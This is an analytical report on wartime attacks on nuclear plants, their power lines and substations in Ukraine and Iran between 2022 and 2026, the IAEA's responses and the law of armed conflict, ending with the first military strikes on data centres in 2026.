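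The penalties have also been light. The General Conference cut off technical assistance to Israel within months of the Osirak raid. More than four years after Russia seized Zaporizhzhia, Grossi was proposing a Russian official for a senior post, though a Russian had also taken charge of the same department in 2015.

### What the principles changed

The principles gave the monitors a specific list of conduct to report on and gave Grossi grounds to call the April 2024 strikes a violation the same day. They also supported his efforts to arrange local truces for power line repairs. But Russian troops stayed, and attacks on staff became more frequent. The plant had lost all off-site power seven times by the day Grossi announced the principles, and 28 times by late November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

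No attack has caused a significant release of radiation, but the principles are only a small part of the reason. The last reactor stopped generating power eight months before Grossi announced them, and the fuel has been cooling ever since, which would give operators more time to respond to a failure. Russia and Ukraine also have their own reasons to avoid a release, since both want to use the plant after the war and fallout could land on either country.

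Both governments still deny attacking the plant. Ukraine openly claims strikes on Russian oil refineries, and Russia openly claims strikes on Ukrainian energy sites, so these denials suggest that both see hitting a reactor as different. But they were already blaming each other for shelling the plant in August 2022, nine months before Grossi set out the five principles. He put in writing an expectation that both governments already acknowledged in public, and added protection for staff and power lines, which neither army has consistently respected.

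## Attacks on power lines, substations and shielding in Ukraine, 2022–2026

An attacker can endanger a nuclear plant from many kilometres away by cutting off its electricity. In late 2024, damage about 17 kilometres from the Zaporizhzhia plant disconnected its last 750-kilovolt line for just over 30 hours, according to the IAEA's *Update 261* (2024). The danger from losing all outside power depends largely on how long the fuel has been cooling.

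### How quickly the fuel heats up

Engineers often estimate the heat from a shut reactor with a formula named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner:

P = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P₀ is the reactor's thermal power while it was running, T is how long it ran, and t is the time since it shut down, with both times in seconds. Each Zaporizhzhia reactor produced about 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat. If one ran for a year, then a day after shutdown the bracket is 0.103 − 0.032, or 0.071, and the fuel gives off about 14 MW. Four years after shutdown, the bracket is about 0.001 and the heat is about 0.2 MW.

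If the pumps stopped while the reactor's cooling circuit held 300 tonnes of water at 40°C, 14 MW of heat would bring the water to boiling point in about an hour and a half. At 0.2 MW, this would take more than four days, and boiling would then remove only about 8 tonnes a day. Operators would probably have at least another week or two to add water before the fuel was exposed.

The last reactor at Zaporizhzhia stopped generating in September 2022, so the fuel there would heat up more slowly without cooling than fuel in a reactor that had just shut down. World Nuclear News reported that during the blackout that began on 25 November 2026, staff switched off all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. The water warmed but stayed within normal limits, and staff planned to restart the pumps from time to time.

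The estimate depends heavily on how long the fuel was in use. If it had run for three years, the formula gives about 0.5 MW after four years of cooling, and the water would boil in less than two days. Operators normally replace part of the fuel each year, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates. The formula leaves out the spent-fuel pools, where staff kept the pumps running at two units in November. Instruments, ventilation and heating also need electricity. The whole plant was drawing 11 MW after its reconnection in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

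### Twenty-eight blackouts

Before the war, four 750-kilovolt lines and six 330-kilovolt backup lines served the Zaporizhzhia plant. By the end of 2025 it had only the 750-kilovolt Dniprovska line and the 330-kilovolt Ferosplavna-1 line. Ferosplavna-1 failed on 10 February 2026, reportedly because of military activity near the neighbouring thermal power station (IAEA's *Update 341*). It later came back into service, but Dniprovska has been off since 24 March.

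| Blackout | Lines that failed | Time on diesel generators |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September to 23 October 2025 | The last working line | One month, the longest so far |
| 13 December 2025 | Both lines | More than two hours |
| 20 August to 7 September 2026 | Ferosplavna-1 | 18 days |
| 8 November 2026 | Ferosplavna-1 | About 15 hours |
| From 25 November 2026 | Ferosplavna-1 | In its tenth day on 4 December |

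The blackouts have become much more frequent. The IAEA counts 28 so far, and the one in December 2025 was the 12th (IAEA's *Update 333*), so 16 have come since then. Ukraine's energy ministry counts 17 in 2026 alone, at least one more than the IAEA does.

A long blackout is dangerous mainly because the generators may run out of diesel. The plant had expected a delivery in May 2026, but military activity prevented it. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) reports that by late August workers were bringing in several dozen tonnes from two nearby stores. Grossi warned of a "station blackout", the loss of both the grid and the generators, within about ten days. The plant's management said it had enough fuel but could not restock because of shelling on the access roads.

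In November, four of the plant's 19 generators started automatically. Staff later shut down two of them and turned off the heating to save diesel, although the temperature was close to freezing. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days at that rate. Running out would not cause an immediate meltdown, because the nuclear fuel has cooled enough, but operators would have to get water to six reactors and their spent fuel pools in wartime without normal power.

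### Local truces for repairs

The IAEA arranged its first truce for repairs in October 2025, to end the month-long blackout. For each truce, the agency negotiates a place and a period with Russia and Ukraine, soldiers clear mines, and technicians repair the equipment while IAEA staff watch, though fighting continues elsewhere. The seventh truce, in September 2026, gave Ukrainian technicians three days to repair Ferosplavna-1 when the plant was running short of diesel.

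Repair work can be dangerous even during a truce. On 5 June 2026, the first day of the sixth truce, some Russian soldiers were hurt during demining, Xinhua's *IAEA chief calls for restraint, adherence to ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported. The head of Rosatom said that day that Ukrainian drones had struck the plant and injured three engineers. Ukraine said it remained committed to the truce. Crews finished the repairs later that month, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA says repairs completed on key power line at Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant* (2026). But inspectors then found more damage, and the Dniprovska line stayed off (Anews' *IAEA seeks 9th local ceasefire at Ukraines Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026)).

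Repairs made during these truces can be short-lived. Drones hit transformers at the thermal power station on three days in September 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Series of drone attacks disrupt power supply near Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant*. The eighth truce took effect on 15 October, and technicians worked about 2 kilometres from the nuclear plant, within earshot of drones and gunfire. On 20 November, shelling destroyed a transformer they had repaired (UA.News' *A transformer was destroyed again near the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*). The truces protect repair crews while they work, but neither army has promised to spare the equipment afterwards.

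Both governments can accept such a truce because it does not settle who owns the plant, and both want to avoid an accident. Neither risks much by shooting again once the crews leave, because the IAEA does not say who fired.

The location of the damage suggests who caused it. The plant's Russian-run management said the November 2026 break in the Ferosplavna-1 power line was on the Ukrainian-held side of the Dnipro river (*На ЗАЭС установили место повреждения линии энергоснабжения "Ферросплавная-1"*, 2026, from the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ). Ukraine blamed Russian shelling. Russia is the likelier culprit, since it openly attacks the Ukrainian grid and Ukraine has little reason to shell its own side. By the same reasoning, Ukraine is the likelier source of the drones that hit transformers at the Russian-held thermal station, though neither attribution is proven.

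By the end of November the IAEA was seeking a ninth truce. Rosatom's head expected it to begin on 5 December, but Russian officials said that Ukraine had not replied, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. On 4 December, with the plant still running on diesel generators, its spokeswoman told Russian media that she had no new information about a truce (ПРАЙМ).

### Substations and the running reactors

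Ukraine's three other nuclear power stations, Rivne, Khmelnytskyi and South Ukraine, are still operating. If one of their reactors shuts down and then loses power, its operators have hours before the water boils, while those at Zaporizhzhia have days. An attack on the grid can cause the shutdown and the loss of power at once, because a running reactor needs the grid to take its output and to power its pumps.

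Both connections run through substations, which change the voltage and route the current. When strikes damage them, operators reduce output as a precaution. They did so at all three plants twice in less than two weeks in late 2024 (IAEA's *Update 262* (2024)), and again at Rivne and Khmelnytskyi after attacks that affected several substations (IAEA's *Update 334*).

In early 2026 attacks on one part of the grid affected several nuclear sites, though the safety systems worked. Power lines to neighbouring countries disconnected, and lines inside Ukraine then failed one after another. The IAEA's *Update 339* reports that one reactor shut down automatically, others cut their output, and the Chernobyl site ran on generators for about an hour.

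The IAEA sent a team to more than ten substations in December 2025 to assess the damage and suggest ways to make the power supply more resilient (IAEA's *Update 331*). A later mission visited ten substations, including some new ones, according to ReliefWeb. In autumn 2026 Ukraine's foreign minister said the agency would send missions to 19 substations. That November, nuclear regulators from 38 countries warned that Russian strikes on the grid were raising the risk of an accident. The head of Norway's regulator expected the coming winter to be the most dangerous yet, because drones now carried more explosive and hit more accurately.

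### The loss of the Kakhovka reservoir

The Zaporizhzhia plant used to draw its cooling water from the Kakhovka reservoir on the Dnipro. On 6 June 2023 the dam burst while Russian troops held it, and within days the water was too low for the plant to pump. Ukraine accused Russia of blowing up the dam, and Russia blamed Ukrainian shelling. Most outside investigators thought an explosion inside the structure was the most likely cause.

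The plant still had a separate cooling pond, and staff drilled 11 wells that supply about 250 cubic metres of water an hour to smaller ponds, where sprays cool it. Evaporating that much water would remove roughly 160 MW of heat, far more than the six shut reactors produce. But a single running reactor must shed about 2,000 MW. The wells can keep the plant cool while it is shut, but they don't supply enough water to restart it.

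Ukrainian military intelligence says the main pond has fallen to 12.27 metres, below the required minimum of 15. The low level matters more for restarting the reactors than for cooling them while they are shut down. The IAEA's experts still called cooling water one of the site's most challenging safety topics in November 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Electricity production at Ukrainian nuclear plants returns to normal after Russian attacks* (2025).

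### The drone that hit Chernobyl's shelter

At 1:50 a.m. on 14 February 2025, a drone hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch over the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986, and started a fire. IAEA staff heard the explosion from their dormitory on the site (IAEA, *Update 275*, 2025). Ukraine said the drone was Russian, and Russia denied it. The arch is about 110 metres high and cost about €1.5 billion, most of it paid by Western governments. It was designed to last a century, keeping radioactive dust in and rain out while workers eventually dismantle the ruined reactor.

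The drone tore a hole of about 15 square metres in the outer cladding. The insulation smouldered for about three weeks, and firefighters had to cut about 300 more openings to reach it. Radiation levels outside did not rise, because the older concrete shelter underneath was still in place. The lasting problem is that the holes let moist air into the space between the arch's two skins, where dried air is meant to keep the steel frame from rusting.

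At the end of November 2025 the IAEA sent more staff to make a full safety assessment (IAEA's *Update 330* (2025)). They found that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, but that its load-bearing frame had no permanent damage. In October 2026 UNN reported that the G7 countries would give €260 million towards restoring it. A long-range attack drone costs perhaps tens of thousands of euros, so the repairs cost thousands of times as much as the weapon.

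Article 56 of Protocol I may not cover this strike. Chernobyl no longer generates electricity, and few people live near it, so an attacker could argue that a hole in the arch would not cause "severe losses" among civilians. The strike was still unlawful if the drone's operators aimed at the arch, which is a civilian object with no apparent military use. If the drone was heading elsewhere, the strike's legality depends on whether they took enough care.

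### Why the law protects the station but not its power supply

Article 56 does not list substations or power lines among the works it protects. It also limits attacks on military objectives "in the vicinity of" a nuclear power station, which arguably covers the switchyard at the thermal station beside Zaporizhzhia. The phrase much less plausibly covers a power line 17 kilometres away or a substation in another region.

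The general rules apply to the rest of the grid. A substation that supplies arms factories, railways or bases may be a military objective. An attacker must then weigh the expected harm to civilians, including any foreseeable danger at a reactor. But the attacker can argue that it expected the plant's backup generators to start, as they have in every blackout so far, so reliable backup power makes an attack on the plant's power supply easier to justify.

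Article 56 even gives attackers a reason to choose the grid, because a nuclear station that powers military operations keeps its protection if cutting a line would cut off that power.

Prosecutors can pursue cases over strikes on the grid without showing that the strikes endangered a reactor. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officers and officials over attacks on Ukraine's electricity system in 2022 and 2023. They are accused of directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive harm to civilians. Russia rejects the court's authority, and none of the four is in custody.

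The proposals to protect off-site power differ mainly in how much of the grid they would cover. Grossi's five principles cover it only for Zaporizhzhia and are not legally binding. The broadest Geneva draft would have protected off-site power everywhere, but few armies would accept that, because the same substations power their enemy's war effort.

A shorter list might be easier to agree on. The IAEA's missions have identified perhaps 20 substations that matter most to nuclear safety, though the missions assess damage and repairs and give the sites no legal status. Russia and Ukraine could agree to spare those substations, much as India and Pakistan agree to spare each other's nuclear installations. The list would also show an attacker where a strike would do the most harm, though Russia probably knows that already. The larger weakness is that failures can start elsewhere and spread. In early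 2026 the trouble began with lines to neighbouring countries, so protecting 20 substations would not have been enough. An agreement on data centres would have the same problem, since they too depend on the grid.

In March 2025 the United States persuaded Russia and Ukraine to try a much broader rule, a 30-day halt to strikes on energy sites. Each soon accused the other of repeated violations, and the halt lapsed in April. Ukraine's nuclear power company, Energoatom, argues that the Zaporizhzhia plant's safety can be guaranteed only if the plant returns to Ukrainian control. That would free the staff from working under occupation and make repairs easier. But strikes on the grid still force the three running plants that Ukraine already controls to cut output.

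Larger diesel stocks would help the Zaporizhzhia plant get through blackouts, even without an agreement on which targets are off limits. In early November 2026 the plant had enough fuel to run a limited number of generators for about two weeks, half the length of the blackout in autumn 2025. The IAEA has urged the plant to store more, but fuel tankers would need a safe road to reach it.

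## Open strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, 2025–2026

On 13 June 2025, Israel began openly bombing nuclear sites in Iran that it had probably been sabotaging in secret for years. The IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement the day before, and inspectors were still in the country. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, using bombs built to reach underground halls, and President Trump announced the strikes on television within hours. The fighting stopped on 24 June. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, starting a longer war that spread to the Gulf states.

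### Four sites in June 2025

All four main targets were under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors had visited each in the month before the war. The table draws on the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and on two bulletins the agency issued during the fighting, *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) and *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025).

| Site | Last inspection | Damage | Radiation |
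|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, two enrichment plants | 11 June | Israel destroyed the above-ground plant and the power supply; bombs also reached the underground halls | Contamination inside, none outside |
| Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain | 10 June | American bombs probably did "very significant" damage | Iran's regulator reported no rise outside |
| Isfahan, uranium conversion and fuel plants | 9 June | Both attackers hit buildings, and the Americans hit tunnel entrances | No rise outside |
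| Arak (Khondab), an unfinished research reactor | 14 May | Israel hit the reactor and the heavy-water plant beside it | None expected, because the reactor held no nuclear material |

The contamination inside Natanz consisted of uranium compounds, which are dangerous to inhale or swallow, and toxic fluorides. Grossi said people working there could manage the risk with respirators. Israel said it struck the Arak reactor to stop Iran from ever using it to make plutonium. As at Osirak, Israel attacked before the reactor had been loaded with fuel. Israeli bombs also destroyed two buildings at the Karaj centrifuge workshop, the target of the 2021 drone attack.

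Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA is sure that the attacks affected eight of them. Iran says the attacks also hit a ninth, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan it had declared on 12 June. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

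Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists and engineers in the same campaign, according to its ambassador to France. One was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a car bomb in 2010. Israel had never admitted the earlier killings of Iranian scientists, but this time its army published names within two days. The ambassador said the men had been working on a nuclear weapon, but weapons research alone would not normally make them lawful targets. Israel would have to show that each of them belonged to the armed forces or was taking a direct part in hostilities. Several were university professors. Some died at home along with relatives, and an attacker has to weigh the relatives' deaths even if the scientist is a lawful target.

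### Which sites the war of 2026 reached

The new war did less damage to the enrichment plants, which were already in ruins, but it came closer to a working power reactor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), from early June, confirms from satellite images that strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and other buildings on the site. The Washington Examiner's *UN nuclear watchdog says Iran nuclear site damaged in strikes* (2026) reported that the agency expected no radiological consequences from the damaged entrances. On 27 March an attack severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab, which contains no declared nuclear material. Iran said that attackers on the same day also struck a plant at Ardakan that makes yellowcake, a concentrate of natural uranium. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear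 facilities* (2026) noted no reports of increased radiation off the site.

The power reactor is at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast. Iraq bombed the site in the 1980s while the plant was under construction, and Russia later finished the plant and still helps to run it. On the evening of 17 March 2026 a projectile destroyed a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Grossi responded that any attack "at or near" a nuclear power plant violates the seven pillars, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. On 4 April a fragment from another strike killed a worker. Two days later Reuters (2026) reported that the agency had found the mark of a strike 75 metres from the site's perimeter, but the reactor was undamaged.

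The IAEA's June report dates Iran's notices of attacks on Bushehr to 4, 17 and 24 March and 27 April. But the American Nuclear Society calls the strike of 4 April the fourth in recent weeks. The agency may have swapped the months of the first and last dates, since 4 April and 27 March would fit the other accounts better.

Nuclear sites outside Iran also came under threat. On 21 March, the day of one of the attacks on Natanz, the IAEA was checking reports of strikes near Dimona, the site of Israel's unsafeguarded reactor. International SOS's *IAEA monitoring recent developments at nuclear-related sites, no abnormal radiation levels detected* (2026) says that the agency had no sign of damage there. The strikes were presumably Iranian, and the timing suggests retaliation. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and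 operators had to use diesel generators. In a speech published by the IAEA (2026), Grossi did not name an attacker but told the Board that the incident had seriously compromised nuclear safety and that an attack on any facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo".

### Self-defence against a bomb that did not exist

Israel argued in 2025 that it had to act before it was too late because Iran was close to building a nuclear weapon. It also described the strikes as part of an ongoing conflict, citing Iran's missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024. Trump told Congress that the United States had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. Vice President Vance called the American strikes "very narrowly tailored" to destroying Fordow and dismantling the weapons programme. In April 2026 the White House again listed preventing an Iranian bomb among the aims of the war.

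The argument that Israel and Iran were already in conflict is stronger than any Begin could offer in 1981, since Iran had attacked Israel in 2024, whereas Iraq had last fought Israel in 1973. But Israel and Iran had last exchanged fire more than seven months before the strikes, and self-defence does not extend to punishing an attack that is over. The argument that Iran would soon have a bomb has the same weakness as the argument made about Iraq at Osirak. American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Grossi said there was no evidence of one, though he considered Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium a serious concern.

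Force in self-defence must also be necessary, and both attacks interrupted negotiations. The United States and Iran had planned another round of talks for 15 June 2025. Grossi attended their indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026, two days before the bombing. Defenders of the strikes can reply that Iran was using the time to enrich uranium. Its stock enriched to 60 per cent had grown from about 182 kilograms in November 2024 to an estimated 440.9 kilograms by June 2025.

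According to Dawn, Iran told a special session of the Board in 2026 that the two countries had carried out 17 waves of strikes on its safeguarded sites, and that these were war crimes and acts of aggression. Iran cited Resolution 487, in which the Security Council condemned the Osirak raid. The charge of aggression is stronger, because whether bombing an enrichment plant is a war crime depends on whether the plant was a military objective. A plant that enriched uranium far beyond what any power station needs arguably was.

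### How other governments divided

The United States had voted to condemn Israel in 1981, but in 2025 it was one of the attackers, and its veto power meant that the Security Council could not condemn the strikes. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution that never came to a vote. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and Chancellor Merz of Germany said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. Japan's foreign minister, however, strongly condemned Israel's first strikes, and President Macron of France said that the American strikes had no legal basis, though he shared their aim. This criticism from American allies is some evidence of a norm, but neither country imposed any penalty.

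At the IAEA's General Conference that September, Iran proposed a resolution, backed by Russia, China and a few others, that condemned the June strikes and told all states to refrain from attacking peaceful nuclear facilities. Iran's deputy nuclear chief, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said Washington was pressing members to block the text and had threatened to cut off assistance to the agency, according to ANI's *Iran to push resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites at IAEA meeting* (2025). Western diplomats gave reporters a similar account of the lobbying. On 18 September Iran withdrew the draft before the vote and asked to postpone it to the next year's conference.

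By then the Board was focusing on Iran's own conduct. It voted to demand information and access in November 2025 and June 2026, and on 9 September 2026 it reported Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. The votes in favour rose from 19 to 21 to 23, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*, AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) and ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against all three resolutions. The Board's membership changes only at the General Conference in mid-September, so the same countries were members for all three votes. At least four governments therefore moved towards the Western position while the bombing was going on.

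At the 2026 conference, Iran asked whether the agency should suspend the United States, the Azerbaijani outlet 1news reported. Iran relied on the clause about persistent violations. In 1982 the United States had argued that Israel's single raid did not meet that standard. That defence would be harder to make now, since Iran counted 18 waves of attacks. But the Board would have to recommend suspension, and it had just reported Iran.

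Iran and 14 other states also issued a joint statement that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and that silence risked making such attacks normal. The signatories listed by the Iranian news site Tabnak include Iraq, which had bombed Bushehr, and Russia, which was occupying Zaporizhzhia. No Gulf monarchy signed, although the drone strike at Barakah had alarmed the whole region. By comparison, 63 states voted for the resolution on Ukraine's nuclear plants that week. An Egyptian text calling for safeguards on every nuclear facility in the Middle East passed by 112 votes to none, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad.

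The Security Council took up the Board's report after Russia and China tried to block the meeting and lost a procedural vote 11 to 2, with two abstentions (Tabnak). Either country can veto new sanctions. Meanwhile, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, Trump said he was ready to strike "Pickaxe", a mountain site near Natanz, if a threat arose there. Iran had been building at the site since the sabotage of 2020. RES/444 had condemned threats of attack as well as attacks.

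### What the inspectors lost

Before the war the IAEA could estimate Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, including the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day of the Board's vote.

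Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Nobody outside Iran can say whether the uranium is still there.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three plants with more than 20,000 centrifuges, so Iran has lost most of its capacity to enrich uranium. It would need little of that capacity to bring its 60 per cent stock to weapons grade, however, because most of the enrichment work is already done. Standard enrichment formulas suggest that about 50 kilograms of this uranium would yield enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, and the whole stock enough for about nine. A single linked group of 174 of Iran's IR-6 centrifuges could process 50 kilograms in roughly a month, if each performs at the commonly estimated rate. Some centrifuges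 probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, possibly at the plant that the IAEA has never seen.

At the Board in November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They quoted Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections depended on an end to the attacks and credible assurances against new ones, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. The bombing doesn't remove Iran's legal obligation to admit inspectors, but it gives Iran less reason to cooperate, as governments had warned after Osirak. Hardliners in Iran's parliament now say that inspections could invite more attacks.

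### Whether the norm has collapsed or narrowed

The pattern of attacks in June 2025 fits a norm that has narrowed to protect sites that could spread radiation, rather than one that has collapsed. The seven facilities with nuclear material that the attacks affected processed or stored uranium, and the only reactor among the targets was empty. The 13 unaffected facilities included Bushehr, a store of radioactive waste and the 5-megawatt research reactor in Tehran, a city that Israel was bombing heavily. Three very small reactors at Isfahan were also unaffected, although bombs hit other buildings in the same complex.

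Israel also seemed anxious not to be seen as attacking Bushehr. On 19 June 2025 a military spokesman said Israel had struck the plant, but an official withdrew the statement the same day, calling it a mistake. At the time, Israel was announcing its strikes on Natanz, Isfahan and Arak.

The attackers may have had reasons other than stigma for this care. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and is a poor source of material for a bomb, so destroying it would have gained them little. A strike might have killed Russian staff. Grossi had warned that a direct hit could cause a very large release of radioactivity, and people in the Gulf states, where the United States has bases, drink desalinated seawater. Any of these reasons could explain the restraint, and the records of Israeli and American planning are still secret.

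The norm was probably never much wider. American aircraft bombed two fuelled research reactors in Iraq in 1991. The attackers in 2025 were more careful, so restraint towards fuelled reactors may have grown. Safeguarded sites that pose little radiation danger never had reliable protection, but after Osirak an attacker could at least expect unanimous condemnation.

The strikes around Bushehr in 2026 suggest that even the narrower restraint applies only to the reactor building rather than the whole site. Guided bombs usually land within metres of their target, so whatever landed 350 metres from the reactor was probably aimed there or had gone far off course. The drone strike at Barakah is more worrying because it damaged the electrical supply of a power station with working reactors.

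## The first military strikes on data centres, 2026

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, eleven weeks before the drone strike at the country's Barakah nuclear plant. Amazon Web Services rents computing power and storage to other organisations. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the attack as the first documented case of deliberate military strikes on commercial data centres. By December, American or Israeli forces had hit data centres in Iran, and Russia and Ukraine had hit each other's.

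### Iranian drones and the Amazon sites

The drones started fires and damaged the buildings. They also disrupted the power supply, and water from the firefighting caused further damage, according to an Amazon statement quoted by The Intercept. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that debris from another strike that morning damaged a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain. Iran may not have aimed at that one. People in the UAE lost access to some banking, payment and food-delivery apps, and the two Emirati sites were still not working normally on 11 March.

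Data centres in Iran soon came under attack too. According to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, American and Israeli strikes hit at least two in Tehran on 5 March. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, citing a Bloomberg report, links the Tehran targets to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to an analysis published by Georgia Tech.

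The same day, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "enemy technology infrastructure" in the region. The list contained 29 targets, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sites, according to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*. On 31 March, Iranian state media threatened about a dozen American companies by name. A drone reportedly struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April Iranian media claimed an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai. After another attack on 21 July, Iran said it had hit Amazon again.

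In September Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept at two of the damaged sites and nowhere else. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, which quotes the statement, most customers had recovered by using backups or copying data to other regions.

Iran had also threatened Stargate UAE, a campus for training and running advanced AI. Its developers originally planned for it to cover ten square miles. No strike on it is publicly known, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising the plan because of the Iranian attacks. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

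### Russia's campaign and Ukraine's reply

Russia destroyed a Ukrainian government data centre in February 2022 but did not begin systematic attacks on commercial ones until mid-September 2026. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian-language chronology, lists nine data centres in Kyiv that Russia had hit by 27 September, some more than once. The strikes of 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. A large bank had problems after a strike on Parkovyi, reputedly Ukraine's biggest data centre.

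On 25 September a drone hit an office building that housed a Datagroup data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that four people died in the area, and TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that seven were injured. Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that another company, Cosmonova, had to shut down its data centre, which took several television channels off the air.

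The strikes continued through the autumn. *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), by the Russian state agency Sputnik, used defence ministry reports to count six strikes on five data centres in October. On 19 October a ballistic missile damaged a Datagroup data centre beyond repair, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews reported that drones hit a data centre in Dnipro on the night of 2 December.

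Ukraine retaliated in October with drone strikes on Russian data centres. According to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, drones struck data centres of the internet company Yandex at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. The report also lists strikes on a site of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, at Balakovo on 14 October, and on one serving the social network VKontakte in St Petersburg on 18 October. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* also reports a strike on a facility connected with Russia's Federal Tax Service.

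These strikes interrupted banking, online shopping, taxi apps and Yandex's voice assistant, and some courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. Taxi customers as far away as Serbia complained, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. *The Internet Brief #1*, a newsletter from the data company IPinfo, reported that the share of Yandex Cloud's internet addresses answering IPinfo's external checks fell to about 30 per cent of normal.

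Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days. Russia also requires companies to store data inside the country, whereas Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied countries. The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. When a Russian strike destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, only about one client in 20 was affected, according to a Scientific American article translated by Interfax-Ukraine.

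President Zelensky's suggestion that the Yandex strikes also silenced Russian bots on social media is doubtful. *Yandex outage* (2026), by the internet company Cloudflare, used the company's own traffic data and found that malicious bots had moved to other networks. João found that a popular chart of falling Russian bot traffic mostly showed Yandex's search crawler, the program that collects web pages for its search engine.

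### How the attackers justified the strikes

Iranian state television connected the Amazon sites with "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", but translations of its statement differ on the purpose of the attack. As Just Security quotes it, Iran attacked "to identify" the role of the data centres, which suggests that it did not know what they were doing. The Intercept reports that Iran wanted to highlight their role, which would imply that it already knew. In July Iran made the more definite claim that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

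RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether either enemy used the buildings it hit. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, impose costs on American companies and show civilians that the war could reach them. Those motives fit the choice of targets well, but none of them would make a data centre a lawful target.

Russia gave a military reason for almost every site. It said that Ukrainian military intelligence used the Datagroup centre, and that the centre in Dnipro supplied the army with fast internet for processing intelligence and satellite images. But Russia also called the campaign a "mandatory digital detox", which sounds more like a taunt aimed at the public. *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought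 the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield.

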